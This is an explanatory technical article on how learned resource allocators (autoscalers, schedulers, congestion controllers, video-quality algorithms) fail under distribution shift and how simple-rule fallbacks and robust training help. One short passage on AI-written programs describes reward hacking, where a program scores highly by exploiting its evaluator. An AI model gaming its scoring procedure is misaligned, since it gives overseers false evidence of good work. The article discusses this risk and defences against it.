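# Learned resource allocation under distribution shift: how it fails and how to design fallbacks

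## What learned resource allocation is and how its conditions change

Resource allocation means dividing something limited among competing uses, such as servers among websites, bandwidth among phones, or beds among patients. Computer systems make many of these decisions automatically, and for decades engineers wrote the rules by hand. Learned resource allocation replaces some or all of a hand-written rule with a model trained on past data. A trained model can use resources more efficiently. Gao, Poghosyan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Online Prediction System for Proactive Autoscaling* that a forecasting system at Meta saves 118,000 servers daily. But a trained model reflects the conditions that produced its training data, and those conditions change.

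### The parts of an allocator

An allocator is a component that decides how much of a limited resource each recipient gets. To specify one, an engineer has to name the resource, the observations the allocator receives, the actions it can take, its objective and its constraints. The allocator's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. A learned allocator relies on a trained model to choose those actions.

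An autoscaler, for example, adds servers to an online service when demand rises and removes them when demand falls. The resource is a pool of servers, the observations are recent measurements of load, and the action is the number of servers to run. The objective is to answer requests promptly without paying for idle machines. Constraints include the size of the pool and limits on how fast the number of running servers may change.

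Every half hour, Meta's system forecasts a service's load for the next half hour. It collects the service's traffic in 30-minute buckets and keeps the last 192, or about four days. It fills gaps by interpolation and clips readings more than three standard deviations from the rolling mean. It then splits the series into a daily pattern, a trend and a remainder, and fits a small linear regression to predict the remainder. The forecast, ŷ, is the sum of the daily pattern, the trend and the predicted remainder. This takes under half a second, after which the system discards the model and fits a new one for the next cycle.

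The autoscaler provisions for the forecast plus a safety margin, ŷ + α·σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's errors on its own training window and α is a safety factor that operators set for each service. Suppose, for illustration, that the forecast is 100,000 requests a second, σ is 4,000 and α is 2. The target is then 108,000 requests a second. If each server handles 1,000, the service needs 108 servers, including eight as headroom, which is capacity held in reserve above expected demand. Another rule limits reductions to 5% per cycle, so a service now running 120 servers could drop only to 114 in the next cycle.

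Then the half hour begins and the real requests arrive. The 114 servers can handle 110,000 requests a second, but at 120,000 they fall behind, requests queue, and users notice the delay. Either way, the new measurements enter the window and the cycle repeats. *Predictive Autoscaling in Cloud-Native and Federated Cloud-Edge Computing Environments* (2026) describes the same closed loop for services that run on Kubernetes, the most widely deployed software for managing such fleets. Monitoring signals can arrive late and new capacity needs time to warm up, according to *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026). An allocator therefore acts on slightly old data, and its corrections take effect after a further delay.

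### Three designs

Meta's autoscaler separates the forecast from the allocation. A model predicts expected demand, and a formula then accounts for how much worse it is to have too little capacity than too much. Operators can change α in the formula without changing the model. Google predicts the lifetimes of virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent, to decide where to place them. According to Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, 53% of virtual machines run for less than ten minutes and use a negligible share of resources, while the very few that run for more than 30 days use 18%. A single average lifetime would be misleading, so the model predicts a probability distribution over lifetimes and keeps updating it.

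A second design dispenses with the separate formula and trains the policy itself, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard formalism. At each step the environment is in some state s. The policy picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s and a, and a reward r(s, a) follows. The policy's value function gives the total reward to expect from a state onward, provided the policy stays in control:

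V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from s

The discount factor γ, normally a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For an autoscaler of this type, the state might be the load, the queue length and the number of servers running, and the action might be adding or removing a server. The reward might be a negative number that becomes more negative as server bills and response times increase. Such an autoscaler need not produce an explicit demand forecast. The values it has learned implicitly reflect expected future demand.

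The Chinese retailer JD.com runs an allocator of this design in its advertising system. Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *MaRCA*, divide a fixed computing budget among ad requests, some of which repay expensive processing far better than others. The state covers the user, current traffic and machine utilisation. The actions set which sources of candidate ads to search, which modules to switch on and how many candidates to keep. The reward is revenue, which becomes visible only after a request has passed through every stage. For each request the system picks the action with the highest

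Q(s, a) − λ·C(s, a)

where C is the estimated computing cost and λ works as a price on computation. A separate controller forecasts load ten steps ahead and adjusts λ to keep total use near the budget. In a four-week live test this earned 16.67% more revenue than fixed allocation rules on the same computing resources, and JD.com then moved all production traffic to it, hundreds of billions of requests a day.

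That deployment is unusual. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports that, despite more than a decade of research, reinforcement learning is not in production use at scale for service orchestration, which means deciding how many copies of a service to run and where to put them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) finds that companies that have deployed reinforcement learning confine it to a narrow part of the decision and keep the surrounding controller. JD.com's system roughly fits that description, because its learned values are inputs to a budgeted choice that engineers specified.

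In the newest design, an AI system writes or tunes the allocation program, and ordinary code then makes the decisions. Google's AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best. It produced a scoring function for Borg, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the function had been in production for over a year, with a gain equal to 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The paper also cites engineers' ability to read and debug the function as an advantage. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure and reports new rules for what to keep in cache memory and for how the Spanner database reorganises stored data.

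Code of this kind does not run a trained model when it makes decisions, but it still depends on data. AlphaEvolve tested the Borg function in a simulator built from historical workload snapshots, and *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that evolved policies can overfit the evaluator that selected them. Of the five systems it compares on this point, only AlphaEvolve had reached production.

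In a more recent variant, the language model keeps adjusting the allocation while the system runs. In *CORAL* (2026), an agent reviews engagement and cost for each group of users, shifts serving capacity between groups, and checks the results before making the next change. In a live test with millions of users, its first round cut costs by millions of dollars a year. Its second round increased the savings by 44% with no statistically detectable change in engagement.

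### How conditions change

All of these designs assume that the conditions the allocator meets in use will resemble those that produced its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the two. Let X be what the allocator observes and Y the outcome it needs to predict. For the autoscaler, X is four days of load and Y is the load in the next half hour. Training data come from a joint distribution P_train(X, Y) and operating data from P_op(X, Y), and shift means that these distributions differ. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats Y as random even when X is fixed, which suits demand forecasting because the same four days of load can be followed by different loads in the next half hour. Inputs are in distribution if they resemble the training data and out of distribution otherwise.

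The simplest case is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the input, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. An autoscaler faces covariate shift when a service opens in a large new market and load climbs to levels absent from its training data. The traffic may still follow the same patterns, but the model has no examples at those levels and must extrapolate.

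Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), and it can happen while the inputs look familiar. For example, if an app update makes millions of phones refresh on the hour instead of at scattered times, the morning's load curve looks the same as before up to 9:55, but the load that follows is different. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) describes the equivalent for learned traffic lights, where the same count of waiting cars can lead to a very different next few minutes once drivers' patterns change. More data from before the change would not help, and a check that looks only at inputs can miss the shift.

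A change in the resource is easy to overlook because the demand forecast may still be accurate. Suppose the operator moves the service to new machines that each handle 800 requests a second instead of 1,000. The autoscaler correctly predicts 100,000 requests but still runs too few servers. In reinforcement learning terms, the same action now has a different effect on the next state. Khilji and colleagues note that differences between clusters have this effect even if nothing changes over time, because the same nominal task is a different decision problem on each cluster.

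A learned policy can also cause a shift itself, without any outside event, by steering the system into states that its training never explored. Rotman and colleagues list this among the reasons why training and operating data differ. For example, an autoscaler might be trained on the logs of a cautious predecessor that always kept a third of its servers free. The new policy learns that spare servers cost money and removes them until utilisation reaches 95%. Response times near saturation behave very differently from those at 65%, and the logs contain no data on them. Testing the policy against the same logs would not reveal the problem either. Meta's engineers had a milder version of this problem. Their forecaster followed falling demand so closely that it sometimes cut capacity too far in quiet hours, leaving the service at risk of overload when demand returned. Meta introduced the 5% limit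 on reductions after that experience.

Real events often combine several of these. Gao and colleagues name product changes, seasonal events and infrastructure migrations as the usual causes at Meta, and a migration can change both the traffic and the machines that serve it. They constantly retrain the forecasting model, which adapts to a new traffic pattern within two or three cycles (1 to 1.5 hours), compared with 24 to 48 hours for the older polynomial model. They conclude that the system needs no dedicated drift detection. That conclusion seems too strong, because an hour is a long time to run short of servers, and the same team built automatic alerts for rising forecast error and more frequent underprediction.

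Those alerts serve as a monitor, a component that checks inputs, predictions or outcomes for signs that the allocator is unreliable. A monitor is usually paired with a fallback, a simpler policy or fixed setting that takes over when the learned allocator is not trusted. A switching rule specifies when the monitor's signal triggers the switch to the fallback.

### Why the fallback is usually a simple rule

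A simple rule can be worth keeping even if the learned allocator beats it on average, because average performance and performance in unfamiliar conditions depend on different things. A learned policy performs better by exploiting regularities in the data, such as how load varies over a weekday or the mix of large and small requests. When those regularities fail, it loses its advantage and may do worse than the rule. A rule such as "add servers when utilisation passes 60%" relies on hardly any regularities. It reacts late and needs more spare capacity, but it responds to current load, whatever the cause. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe this tension from a theoretical perspective in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*: algorithms that ignore predictable structure can be conservative, while learned rules often lack any useful worst-case guarantee outside the conditions in which they were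 evaluated.

*Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the mechanism in an experiment where requests for a graphics processor arrive one at a time, and a program must accept or reject each without knowing how many will follow. The baseline is first come, first served. A language model wrote replacements, tuned for average performance on two days of traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the researchers tested them on five later days. The replacements admitted about 30% more value on average, but they did worse than the baseline on 7.5% of request streams and lost an average of 9.2% over the worst 5% of streams. Most of the losses were on short streams. The programs had learned to reject low-value requests and wait for valuable ones, which works well when many more requests are coming but leaves capacity unused when few are. A human-designed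 rule that limits such waiting gained only 6.2% but never fell below the baseline.

The test days came from the same service shortly after the training days, so these failures occurred on unusual inputs under roughly familiar conditions, with no deliberate shift. The trade-off is also not fixed. When Karimi and colleagues scored candidate programs on their worst 5% of results relative to the baseline, the language model produced programs that gained 12.3% and fell behind on fewer than 0.01% of streams. Rotman and colleagues tested a genuine change of conditions, comparing a reinforcement-learning policy for choosing video quality with a simple rule based on how much video the player has buffered. The learned policy did better than the rule whenever training and test conditions matched and usually did worse when they did not.

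Simple rules also rely on assumptions. *LDOS*, an article published by the operating-systems society SIGOPS and written by researchers building an operating system around learned policies, argues that many hand-tuned rules encode beliefs about workloads and hardware that no longer hold. Khilji and colleagues compared a published reinforcement-learning autoscaler with a plain threshold rule in simulation. With fresh measurements, the threshold rule's cost was 86 units lower. When the measurements were ten seconds old, the rule swung between the minimum and maximum number of servers, load repeatedly reached about three times capacity, and its cost was 965 units higher than the learned policy's. A threshold controller modelled on the Kubernetes autoscaler, which ignores deviations under 10% and waits 300 seconds before removing servers, stayed steady on the same stale data, and its cost was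 only 23 units higher than the learned policy's. An operator who responded to stale measurements by falling back from the learned policy to the plain threshold rule would therefore have made performance worse.

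## How learned allocators decide badly outside their training data

A learned autoscaler returns a number of servers for any input, and that number doesn't show whether the model was trained on similar inputs. Some models also report their uncertainty, but they usually estimate it from errors on familiar data. For instance, the safety margin in Meta's autoscaler is a multiple of the forecaster's errors on its training window. If traffic departs from its usual pattern at noon, the margin for the noon forecast is still based on the previous four days, and it can grow only after the unusual readings enter the window. A model can therefore report low uncertainty when its forecast is wrong. The symptoms an operator would see depend on what has changed.

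### Extrapolation beyond observed conditions

When an input lies outside the range of the training data, the prediction depends heavily on the type of model. A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and returns the average outcome of the training examples in each region. An input beyond the highest recorded load gets the outermost region's average, however far beyond it lies. Suppose a tree-based forecaster was trained on loads of up to 100,000 requests a second. If load climbs to 150,000, the operator sees the forecast level off at or below 100,000. Combining hundreds of trees would not expose the problem, because they would all return roughly the same value and the operator could mistake their agreement for certainty. Neural networks often continue whatever slope they had at the edge of the data, which can make a prediction far too high or too low.

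Gohil, Dev and colleagues, in *The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems*, measured this kind of failure on Google's servers. They trained models to predict how much memory bandwidth (the rate at which processors read and write memory) a mix of jobs would use on a given machine. A scheduler could use these predictions to avoid overloading machines. The 1.2 million examples came from four server platforms. On held-out examples from those platforms, the best model, a random forest of decision trees, had an average error of 6.6%. On a fifth platform, absent from the training data, its error was 56%. A neural network's error rose from 7% to 94%.

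A new platform may cause little trouble if its data resembles the training data. Another network, trained on only two of the platforms, had an error of 8% on those two. Its error was about 12% on two unseen platforms with similar-looking data, but again 56% on the fifth, whose data looked quite different.

### Correlations that no longer hold

A model can also fail on inputs well inside the range of its training data. Gohil and colleagues plot memory bandwidth against processor utilisation for two of Google's platforms. On one, the two rise together. On the other, memory bandwidth levels off above 60% processor utilisation because it has reached the machine's limit. The first platform's data contain no machine with idle processors and exhausted memory bandwidth, so a scheduler trained only on them could learn to treat idle processors as a sign of room for another job. On the second platform,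 it would then keep adding jobs to machines at 70% utilisation, and the jobs there would slow each other down. The operator would see slow jobs on machines whose processor graphs show spare capacity.

As with other concept shifts, a check on the inputs could miss this, because 70% utilisation is an ordinary reading. Test scores would not reveal it either if the test data came from the first platform, where the correlation holds.

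### What a simulator leaves out

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and errors on live traffic affect real users, so many policies learn in a simulator. The policy then adapts to the simulator, including whatever the simulator leaves out. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports a large 2019 experiment that showed how much this can matter. The researchers ran Puffer, a public website that streamed live television, and used it to compare algorithms for choosing video quality. A stream is a series of two-second chunks, each available in several sizes. Larger chunks look better, but the picture freezes if one arrives late, so the algorithm has to decide how much of the viewer's connection to use.

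Puffer randomly assigned each session to one of five algorithms, and viewers did not know which. The main comparison ran for about eight months and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing. The simplest algorithm, BBA, bases its decisions on how much video the player has buffered. MPC-HM and RobustMPC-HM plan several chunks ahead using an average of recent connection speeds, and RobustMPC-HM plans more cautiously. Pensieve, the policy in Rotman and colleagues' switching experiment, was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Fugu, the researchers' own design, keeps MPC-HM's planner but replaces the speed average with a neural network trained on Puffer's traffic.

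| Algorithm | Learned component | Time frozen | Picture quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Predictor, trained on live traffic | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC-HM | None | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| BBA | None | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | Whole policy, trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC-HM | None | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Only Fugu beat BBA, the simple buffer rule, on both measures. Streams using Pensieve froze slightly less than those using BBA, but the difference was within the margin of error. Only 4% of streams froze at all, so the 95% confidence intervals on freezing were between ±13% and ±21%, even with at least two and a half years of viewing per algorithm. Earlier papers had reported improvements of about that size from tests lasting hours or days.

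The researchers also trained a second copy of Fugu in an emulator, a test network that replayed recorded connection speeds with a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds. With real viewers, this copy did far worse than the live-trained Fugu and every other algorithm. The two copies had the same design, so the difference almost certainly came from the training environment. The recorded speeds came from a different population of connections, and the replay left out varying delays and competing traffic. Better recordings may not be enough, because Pensieve performed about the same after it was retrained on speeds recorded from Puffer's viewers. An operator with this problem would see excellent scores before launch and poor service from the first day. More testing in the same emulator would not reveal the problem, because the tests would omit the same network conditions as the training.

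Live training was not enough by itself either. Fugu's network predicts a range of possible transmission times for each chunk, with a probability for each. When it gave only a single best guess instead, viewers saw about five times as much freezing.

Yan and colleagues retrained Fugu every day to keep up with changes in the network, but found no benefit over versions up to 11 months old. Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever followed the comparison for almost 900 days in *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024). Daily retraining improved picture quality by 0.17% and reduced freezing by 4% on average, but in some months video froze twice as much with the retrained model as with the unchanged one. They attribute these results to choosing training examples at random. Most sessions are alike, so a random sample contains few of the rare ones that freeze. Their system, Memento, keeps examples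 that have few near neighbours, discards near-duplicates, and retrains only when its collection covers something new. Over nine months on Puffer, it reduced freezing by 14% relative to the unchanged model, with only seven retrainings and a 0.13% loss of picture quality. Choosing examples by the model's error worked less well, because the model then got worse at handling ordinary sessions.

*ScaleBench* (2026) describes simulation as a widely adopted way to evaluate autoscalers, although many recent studies use real clusters. The autoscaler in *KIS-S* (2025) learned entirely in simulation and outperformed threshold rules there, more clearly on regular load than on spikes. The real test cluster could run only one copy of the service on a GPU at a time, so tests there could not show whether the policy would transfer to a larger cluster.

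A test network can also contain something helpful that real networks lack. Astraea is a congestion controller, a program that decides how fast a computer sends data over a shared link. It learned to share links fairly through reinforcement learning, and its developers reported exceptional results. *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control* (Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis, 2025) found that the developers' published code had switched on fair queuing, which makes the link itself divide bandwidth evenly. Without fair queuing, Astraea's fairness was very good within its training range but not exceptional.

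### Misleading measurements

An allocator can also make a decision that would be sensible if its input data were correct. Suppose half of a service's monitoring programs crash and stop reporting. The measured load halves even though the real load has not changed, so the autoscaler removes servers. The operator sees complaints rise while the measured load falls. Checking the allocator's forecasts against later measurements would not reveal the problem, because both rely on the same faulty monitoring data and would therefore agree.

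Mazilu and colleagues document a subtler case in a study of 6,270 data flows. The learned controller Orca relies on the lowest delay and highest bandwidth it has observed on a path. If it joins a link already filled by Cubic, a widely used human-designed controller, the lowest delay it observes includes time spent queuing behind Cubic's data, and the highest bandwidth is only what Cubic has left over. Orca would see similar readings on a slow, distant path, where a low sending rate would be right. When the link had a large buffer, Orca got no bandwidth. BBRv3, a human-designed controller that estimates the same two quantities, also failed to estimate them accurately when Cubic had filled a large buffer, so the problem is not specific to learning.

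Learned controllers can tolerate bad measurements better than fixed rules. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to distort a controller's reading of the lowest delay by up to 50% in either direction. The share of available bandwidth in use fell by 3% for Canopy and 8% for Orca, both learned, compared with 10% for TCP Vegas and 15% for BBR, both human-designed. BBR's share probably fell the most because BBR multiplies estimated bandwidth by the lowest delay to decide how much data to send, so an error in the delay directly changes that amount.

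### Errors that compound

A single bad decision may do little harm if the next one is good, but it does more harm if it takes the system into states that the training data didn't cover.

Suppose an autoscaler decides every 15 seconds, or 240 times an hour, and each decision has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If a mistake affects only its own step, the expected number of bad steps is 0.24 an hour. If a mistake instead leads to unfamiliar states where the policy keeps deciding badly for the rest of the hour, the expected number is about 27. For T decisions with error rate ε, and εT small, the expected number of bad steps is roughly εT in the first case and εT²/2 in the second.

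Many reinforcement-learning methods can also make the policy overconfident in such states. They train the action value Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ·max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The maximum favours actions whose value the model overestimates. Where data are plentiful, later outcomes correct the overestimate. Where there are none, nothing corrects it, and the policy may choose an action because of the error.

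Sage, a congestion controller, learned from recordings of other controllers, so it never observed the results of its own choices during training. Such training can be expected to cause instability, and Mazilu and colleagues found that Sage oscillated outside its training range and was slow to settle on a sending rate. On links with smaller buffers than its training had included, a Sage flow sometimes took the same bandwidth as each competing Cubic flow and sometimes 100 times as much. Each change in Sage's sending rate alters the queue and therefore its next measurement, which probably sustains the oscillation. An operator would see allocations that swing without a matching change in demand, or identical deployments that behave differently.

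### Objectives that stop tracking service quality

A learned allocator improves whatever its reward measures, which is usually a stand-in for what users want. Pensieve's reward counted bitrate, the amount of video data per second, while Puffer scored how close the picture looked to the original. The two often rise together, but a still scene can look good at a bitrate too low for a football match. The other algorithms in the trial used the picture score directly. Yan and colleagues accept that Pensieve might have done better with access to that score, so training in simulation may not fully explain its low picture quality.

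Astraea's reward penalises delay, because long delays usually mean that senders are overloading the link. The penalty works well when all the competing flows slow down as delay rises, but Cubic keeps sending until the buffer overflows. Astraea slows down, Cubic takes the bandwidth it gives up, and the delay remains. Cubic ended up with the whole link in some of Mazilu and colleagues' tests with large buffers. The operator would see a user whose transfers have nearly stopped, although the policy is doing what its training rewarded. The policy's value estimates can remain accurate because they predict the reward rather than the service the user receives.

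AI-written programs face the same problem because they depend on the evaluator that scores them. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) warns that a solution is "only as good as" its evaluator, and advises researchers to use diverse test sets and restrict which parts of the code the AI may edit. The restriction is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score by exploiting the scoring procedure. *AIChilles* (2026) presents an automated way to look for hidden weaknesses in such programs.

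### Energy systems and training for the worst case

The damage a shift does depends on more than its size. Yeh's doctoral thesis, *Learning Decision-Focused Uncertainty Representations* (2026), presents SustainGym, a set of five simulated energy tasks for reinforcement learning. For every task except battery trading in an electricity market, Yeh trained some policies in the original conditions and others in the shifted conditions, then tested both in the shifted conditions.

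| Task | Original conditions | Shifted conditions | Effect of training in the original conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging electric vehicles | Summer 2019 | Summer 2021 | Generally slightly worse |
| Scheduling data-centre work around grid emissions | May 2019 | May 2021 | Almost none |
| Running a gas and steam power plant | No wind power on the grid | 300 megawatts of wind power | Better |
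| Heating and cooling a building | Summer 2004 | Winter 2003 | Much worse |

Most vehicle-charging policies did almost as well when trained on older sessions as on newer ones, even though the data had changed a great deal. Yeh fitted a statistical model to charging sessions at Caltech in summer 2019 and measured how well it described those of summer 2021. Its average log-likelihood, which is higher when a model fits better, was 0.4, compared with 5.5 for a model fitted to the 2021 sessions. One reason the older data did little harm may be that most policies did no better than random actions with either training set.

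In the power-plant task, policies trained with wind power did worse in windy conditions than policies trained without it. Yeh suspects that the more variable conditions made learning harder. If so, training on the conditions a policy will face can still produce a worse policy. In the tasks where Yeh tested them, controllers that planned ahead with an explicit model of the system performed more consistently than most of the learned policies.

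Distributionally robust training tries to prepare a policy for conditions it has not seen. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward under the training dynamics P₀, which give the probability of each next state. Robust training defines a set 𝒫 of plausible dynamics around P₀ and assumes the worst member of the set at every step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P in 𝒫 of E[max Q(s′, a′)], with s′ drawn from P

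A parameter ρ sets the size of 𝒫. In one version, anything may happen with probability ρ. If the worst outcome is a failure state with value zero, the formula reduces to ordinary learning with γ(1 − ρ) in place of γ, so the policy gives less weight to future rewards. Another version allows any dynamics within total variation distance ρ of P₀. In that version, the worst case shifts as much as ρ of the probability from the best outcomes to the worst.

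Yeh tested both on the building task, with a separate agent controlling each zone, using three standard methods of training cooperating agents. The agents have to prepare for the same worst case, because their actions might conflict if each prepared for its own. On a normalised scale, ordinary training scored 0.82 to 0.90 after a change of season, and the total-variation version scored 0.86 to 0.92. After a change of both season and climate, ordinary training scored 0.44 to 0.65 and robust training scored 0.52 to 0.73.

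The thesis reports a gain of 10–40% under the combined shift. The 40% comes from one of the three methods, which rose from 0.44 to 0.63. Another rose by 0.04, from 0.48 to 0.52, which is less than the standard error of about 0.05 over five training runs. The version that reduces γ gained less, and in one seasonal test it scored slightly below ordinary training.

If the real dynamics lie inside 𝒫, the policy's actions are guaranteed to achieve at least the robust value. Outside 𝒫 there is no guarantee. Yeh chose ρ by checking performance in two of the shifted climates, which an operator facing an unforeseen change could not do. In a test on the game StarCraft II, small values of ρ raised the win rate under shift, but larger values made the agents too cautious and lowered it.

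### Where learned allocators held up

Several recent tests favour learned allocators under unfamiliar conditions, though the comparisons need care. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six reinforcement-learning autoscalers on simulated load that wandered at random, then ran them without retraining on five other patterns. The baseline, the standard Kubernetes rule, adjusts the number of servers to keep processors at 70% utilisation. It was the cheapest workable option on every pattern, but on bursty load it missed its service targets 30 times per run, compared with 14 for a learned policy called PPO, which cost 24% more. On sudden spikes, the rule had 15 misses and the best learned policy averaged 19, although according to the abstract the best learned policies have an advantage there too.

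The learned policies may have done better than the rule on bursty load because they ran more servers on average. A rule with a lower utilisation target would also run more servers, but the benchmark tested only a 70% target. The training load ranged from 30 to 250 requests a minute, and only the bursty test pattern went higher, to 300. The order and speed of load changes differed from training, but the policies rarely had to extrapolate to new load levels.

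Chen and colleagues found a clearer advantage for learning in congestion control. Their adversary also varied a link's bandwidth to make each controller perform as badly as possible. Bandwidth use fell by 7% for Canopy and 12% for Orca, both learned controllers, and by 17–30% for four human-designed ones. The learned controllers made larger adjustments and matched them more closely to the changing bandwidth. TCP LP, which lost 30%, backs off at the first sign of congestion to let other traffic pass, and the adversary repeatedly triggered that response. Training Orca on the adversary's traffic raised its bandwidth use in adversarial conditions from 85% to 92% and changed it by less than 1% in normal conditions.

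Mazilu and colleagues found the opposite on changing networks. All the learned controllers they tested, including Orca, underperformed when bandwidth and delay changed during a connection. The results probably differ because of the delay. Orca relies on the lowest delay it has measured, which becomes unreliable when the path's true delay changes. Chen and colleagues kept the link's delay fixed at 10 milliseconds and took their network recordings from the paper that introduced Canopy, so the learned controllers faced hostile versions of fairly familiar conditions.

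Astraea's results also suggest that a learned allocator's design affects how far it generalises. It was trained on links of 40 to 100 megabits a second with delays of 10 to 140 milliseconds. Its fairness declined when bandwidth was outside that range or when both competing flows had longer delays, but it remained fair when only one flow had a delay outside the range. Mazilu and colleagues credit a fixed interval between measurements and a fairness reward that does not depend on delay. Within its training range, Astraea also shared bandwidth well across a chain of three congested links, although its training had not included such a chain.

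An allocator may not need to generalise if AI can write a separate rule for each workload. According to *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (2025), no caching rule (a rule for deciding what to keep in fast memory) performs well in every context. Workloads made up mostly of new objects need a different rule from those that repeatedly request the same objects. *Vulcan* (2025) therefore uses a language model to search for a rule specialised to one workload and setting. With specialised rules, it is more important to notice when the workload changes, because the old rule may no longer suit the new traffic.

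Some AI-written programs rely on workload features that are likely to persist. In *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), an AI system wrote a scheduler for database transactions that cut total completion time by 34% compared with an earlier method. *Let the Barbarians In* reports a 60% cut for a newer program, which orders transactions by how much they conflict with one another. Conflicts arise in any busy database, so this approach is more likely to work on new workloads than one tuned to the timing of a particular day's traffic.

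Another option is to give the model less to decide. In *Learning-Augmented Heuristics* (2026), a pre-trained model sets a few parameters of a simple caching rule, and the rule then handles each request. If the model sets them badly, the cache still follows a working rule, but with poor settings. Across 1,035 recordings of production traffic, this method reduced cache misses more on average than the best existing algorithms, was more robust, and ran as fast as hand-written rules.

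## How wrong forecasts become bad allocations and bad training data

Gohil and colleagues found a 56% error in a model's forecasts of memory bandwidth on an unfamiliar server platform. An operator can't work out from this figure how many jobs would have gone to the wrong machines, because only some forecast errors change the allocation. The allocation also affects what the system records, so a bad allocation can spoil the training data for the next model.

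### Forecast error and decision loss

Suppose an agency has 100 places in a programme and two regions to serve. It forecasts that each region will need 50 places and splits them equally. If both regions turn out to need 60 places, 20 people go unserved, but no other split would have served more. If one region needs 60 and the other 40, 10 people go unserved while 10 places go unused, and a 60/40 split would have served everyone.

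| Actual need | Average forecast error | People unserved | Places idle | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 and 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 and 90 | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

An error of 10 can therefore cost 10 places or none, and an error of 40 can cost none. Ren, Byun and Wilder (2024), in *Decision-Focused Evaluation of Worst-Case Distribution Shift*, call the avoidable part the decision loss. Let Y be the true needs, Ŷ the forecast, and f(Z, Y) the value of allocation Z when the needs are Y. If Z*(Y) is the best feasible allocation for needs Y, then

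decision loss = f(Z*(Y), Y) − f(Z*(Ŷ), Y)

The first term is what the agency could have achieved with perfect knowledge, and the second is what it achieved by trusting the forecast. The result depends on what the agency could decide. If it could have opened 20 more places at short notice, the 20 people left out when both regions needed 60 would count as an avoidable loss too.

Where the operator chooses the total capacity, too much and too little usually have different costs. Suppose turning a person away costs nine times as much as leaving a place idle. A forecast that is 10 too low then does nine times as much damage as one that is 10 too high. To find the best capacity, consider adding one more place. It saves 9 if demand exceeds the current capacity and wastes 1 if it doesn't, so adding places is worthwhile until there is a 90% chance that capacity covers demand. In general, if each unit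 of shortage costs u and each idle unit costs o, capacity should cover demand with probability

u / (u + o)

Meta's safety factor α serves the same purpose. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution, α = 2 covers demand 97.7% of the time, which is the right choice if a missing server costs about 43 times as much as an idle one. If a shift doubles the true spread of errors before the measured σ catches up, the same margin covers demand only 84% of the time. Shortages then occur in about one in six half-hour periods instead of one in 44.

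### The shifts that do most damage

Operators usually stress-test an allocator on the mix of inputs for which the model is least accurate, but a different mix may lead to more harmful allocations. Ren and colleagues give the example of an emergency department with a limited supply of a treatment and two types of patient. The first type has very noisy outcomes but almost never needs the treatment. The second type is easier to predict, but only some of these patients need the treatment. The usual method would test a department full of the first type, where nearly any allocation would be fine because hardly anyone needs the treatment. A day with many patients of the second type could do more harm, because small prediction errors then affect who goes without it.

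Patients also don't arrive independently. One patient with a respiratory illness makes others more likely the same day, and the department has to choose among everyone who is there. Ren and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical model with two levels. The model first draws the kind of day, such as a day during an outbreak, and then draws individual patients from the population typical of such days. A shift can make outbreak days more common, change the mix of patients within each kind of day, or do both. Two parameters limit how far each level may move from the observed data. Within those limits, the method searches for the distribution Q that maximises

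Σⱼ Q(j) · E[decision loss for a group drawn from Qⱼ]

where Q(j) is the probability of a day of kind j and Qⱼ is the mix of patients on such a day.

The search is difficult because the harm from misjudging one patient depends on who else is waiting. Giving the last bed to the wrong person does no harm if nobody else needs it. Ren and colleagues rewrote the problem in a form with diminishing returns, for which a known algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 37% of the best possible value. In practice, with groups of eight people, small enough for a general-purpose solver to handle, the algorithm reached more than 80% of the solver's value in 87% of comparisons and more than 60% in all of them.

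The main experiments used US census data. Each of the 50 states took the place of a kind of day, and people competed for help in groups of 40. The models predicted whether a person was employed, whether their income was above $50,000, or the income itself. The simplest allocation, top-k, gives a programme's k places to the people with the highest predicted need. The researchers also tested a version in which people with more education cost more to help, a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups, and cash payments from a budget, where money does more good for poorer people.

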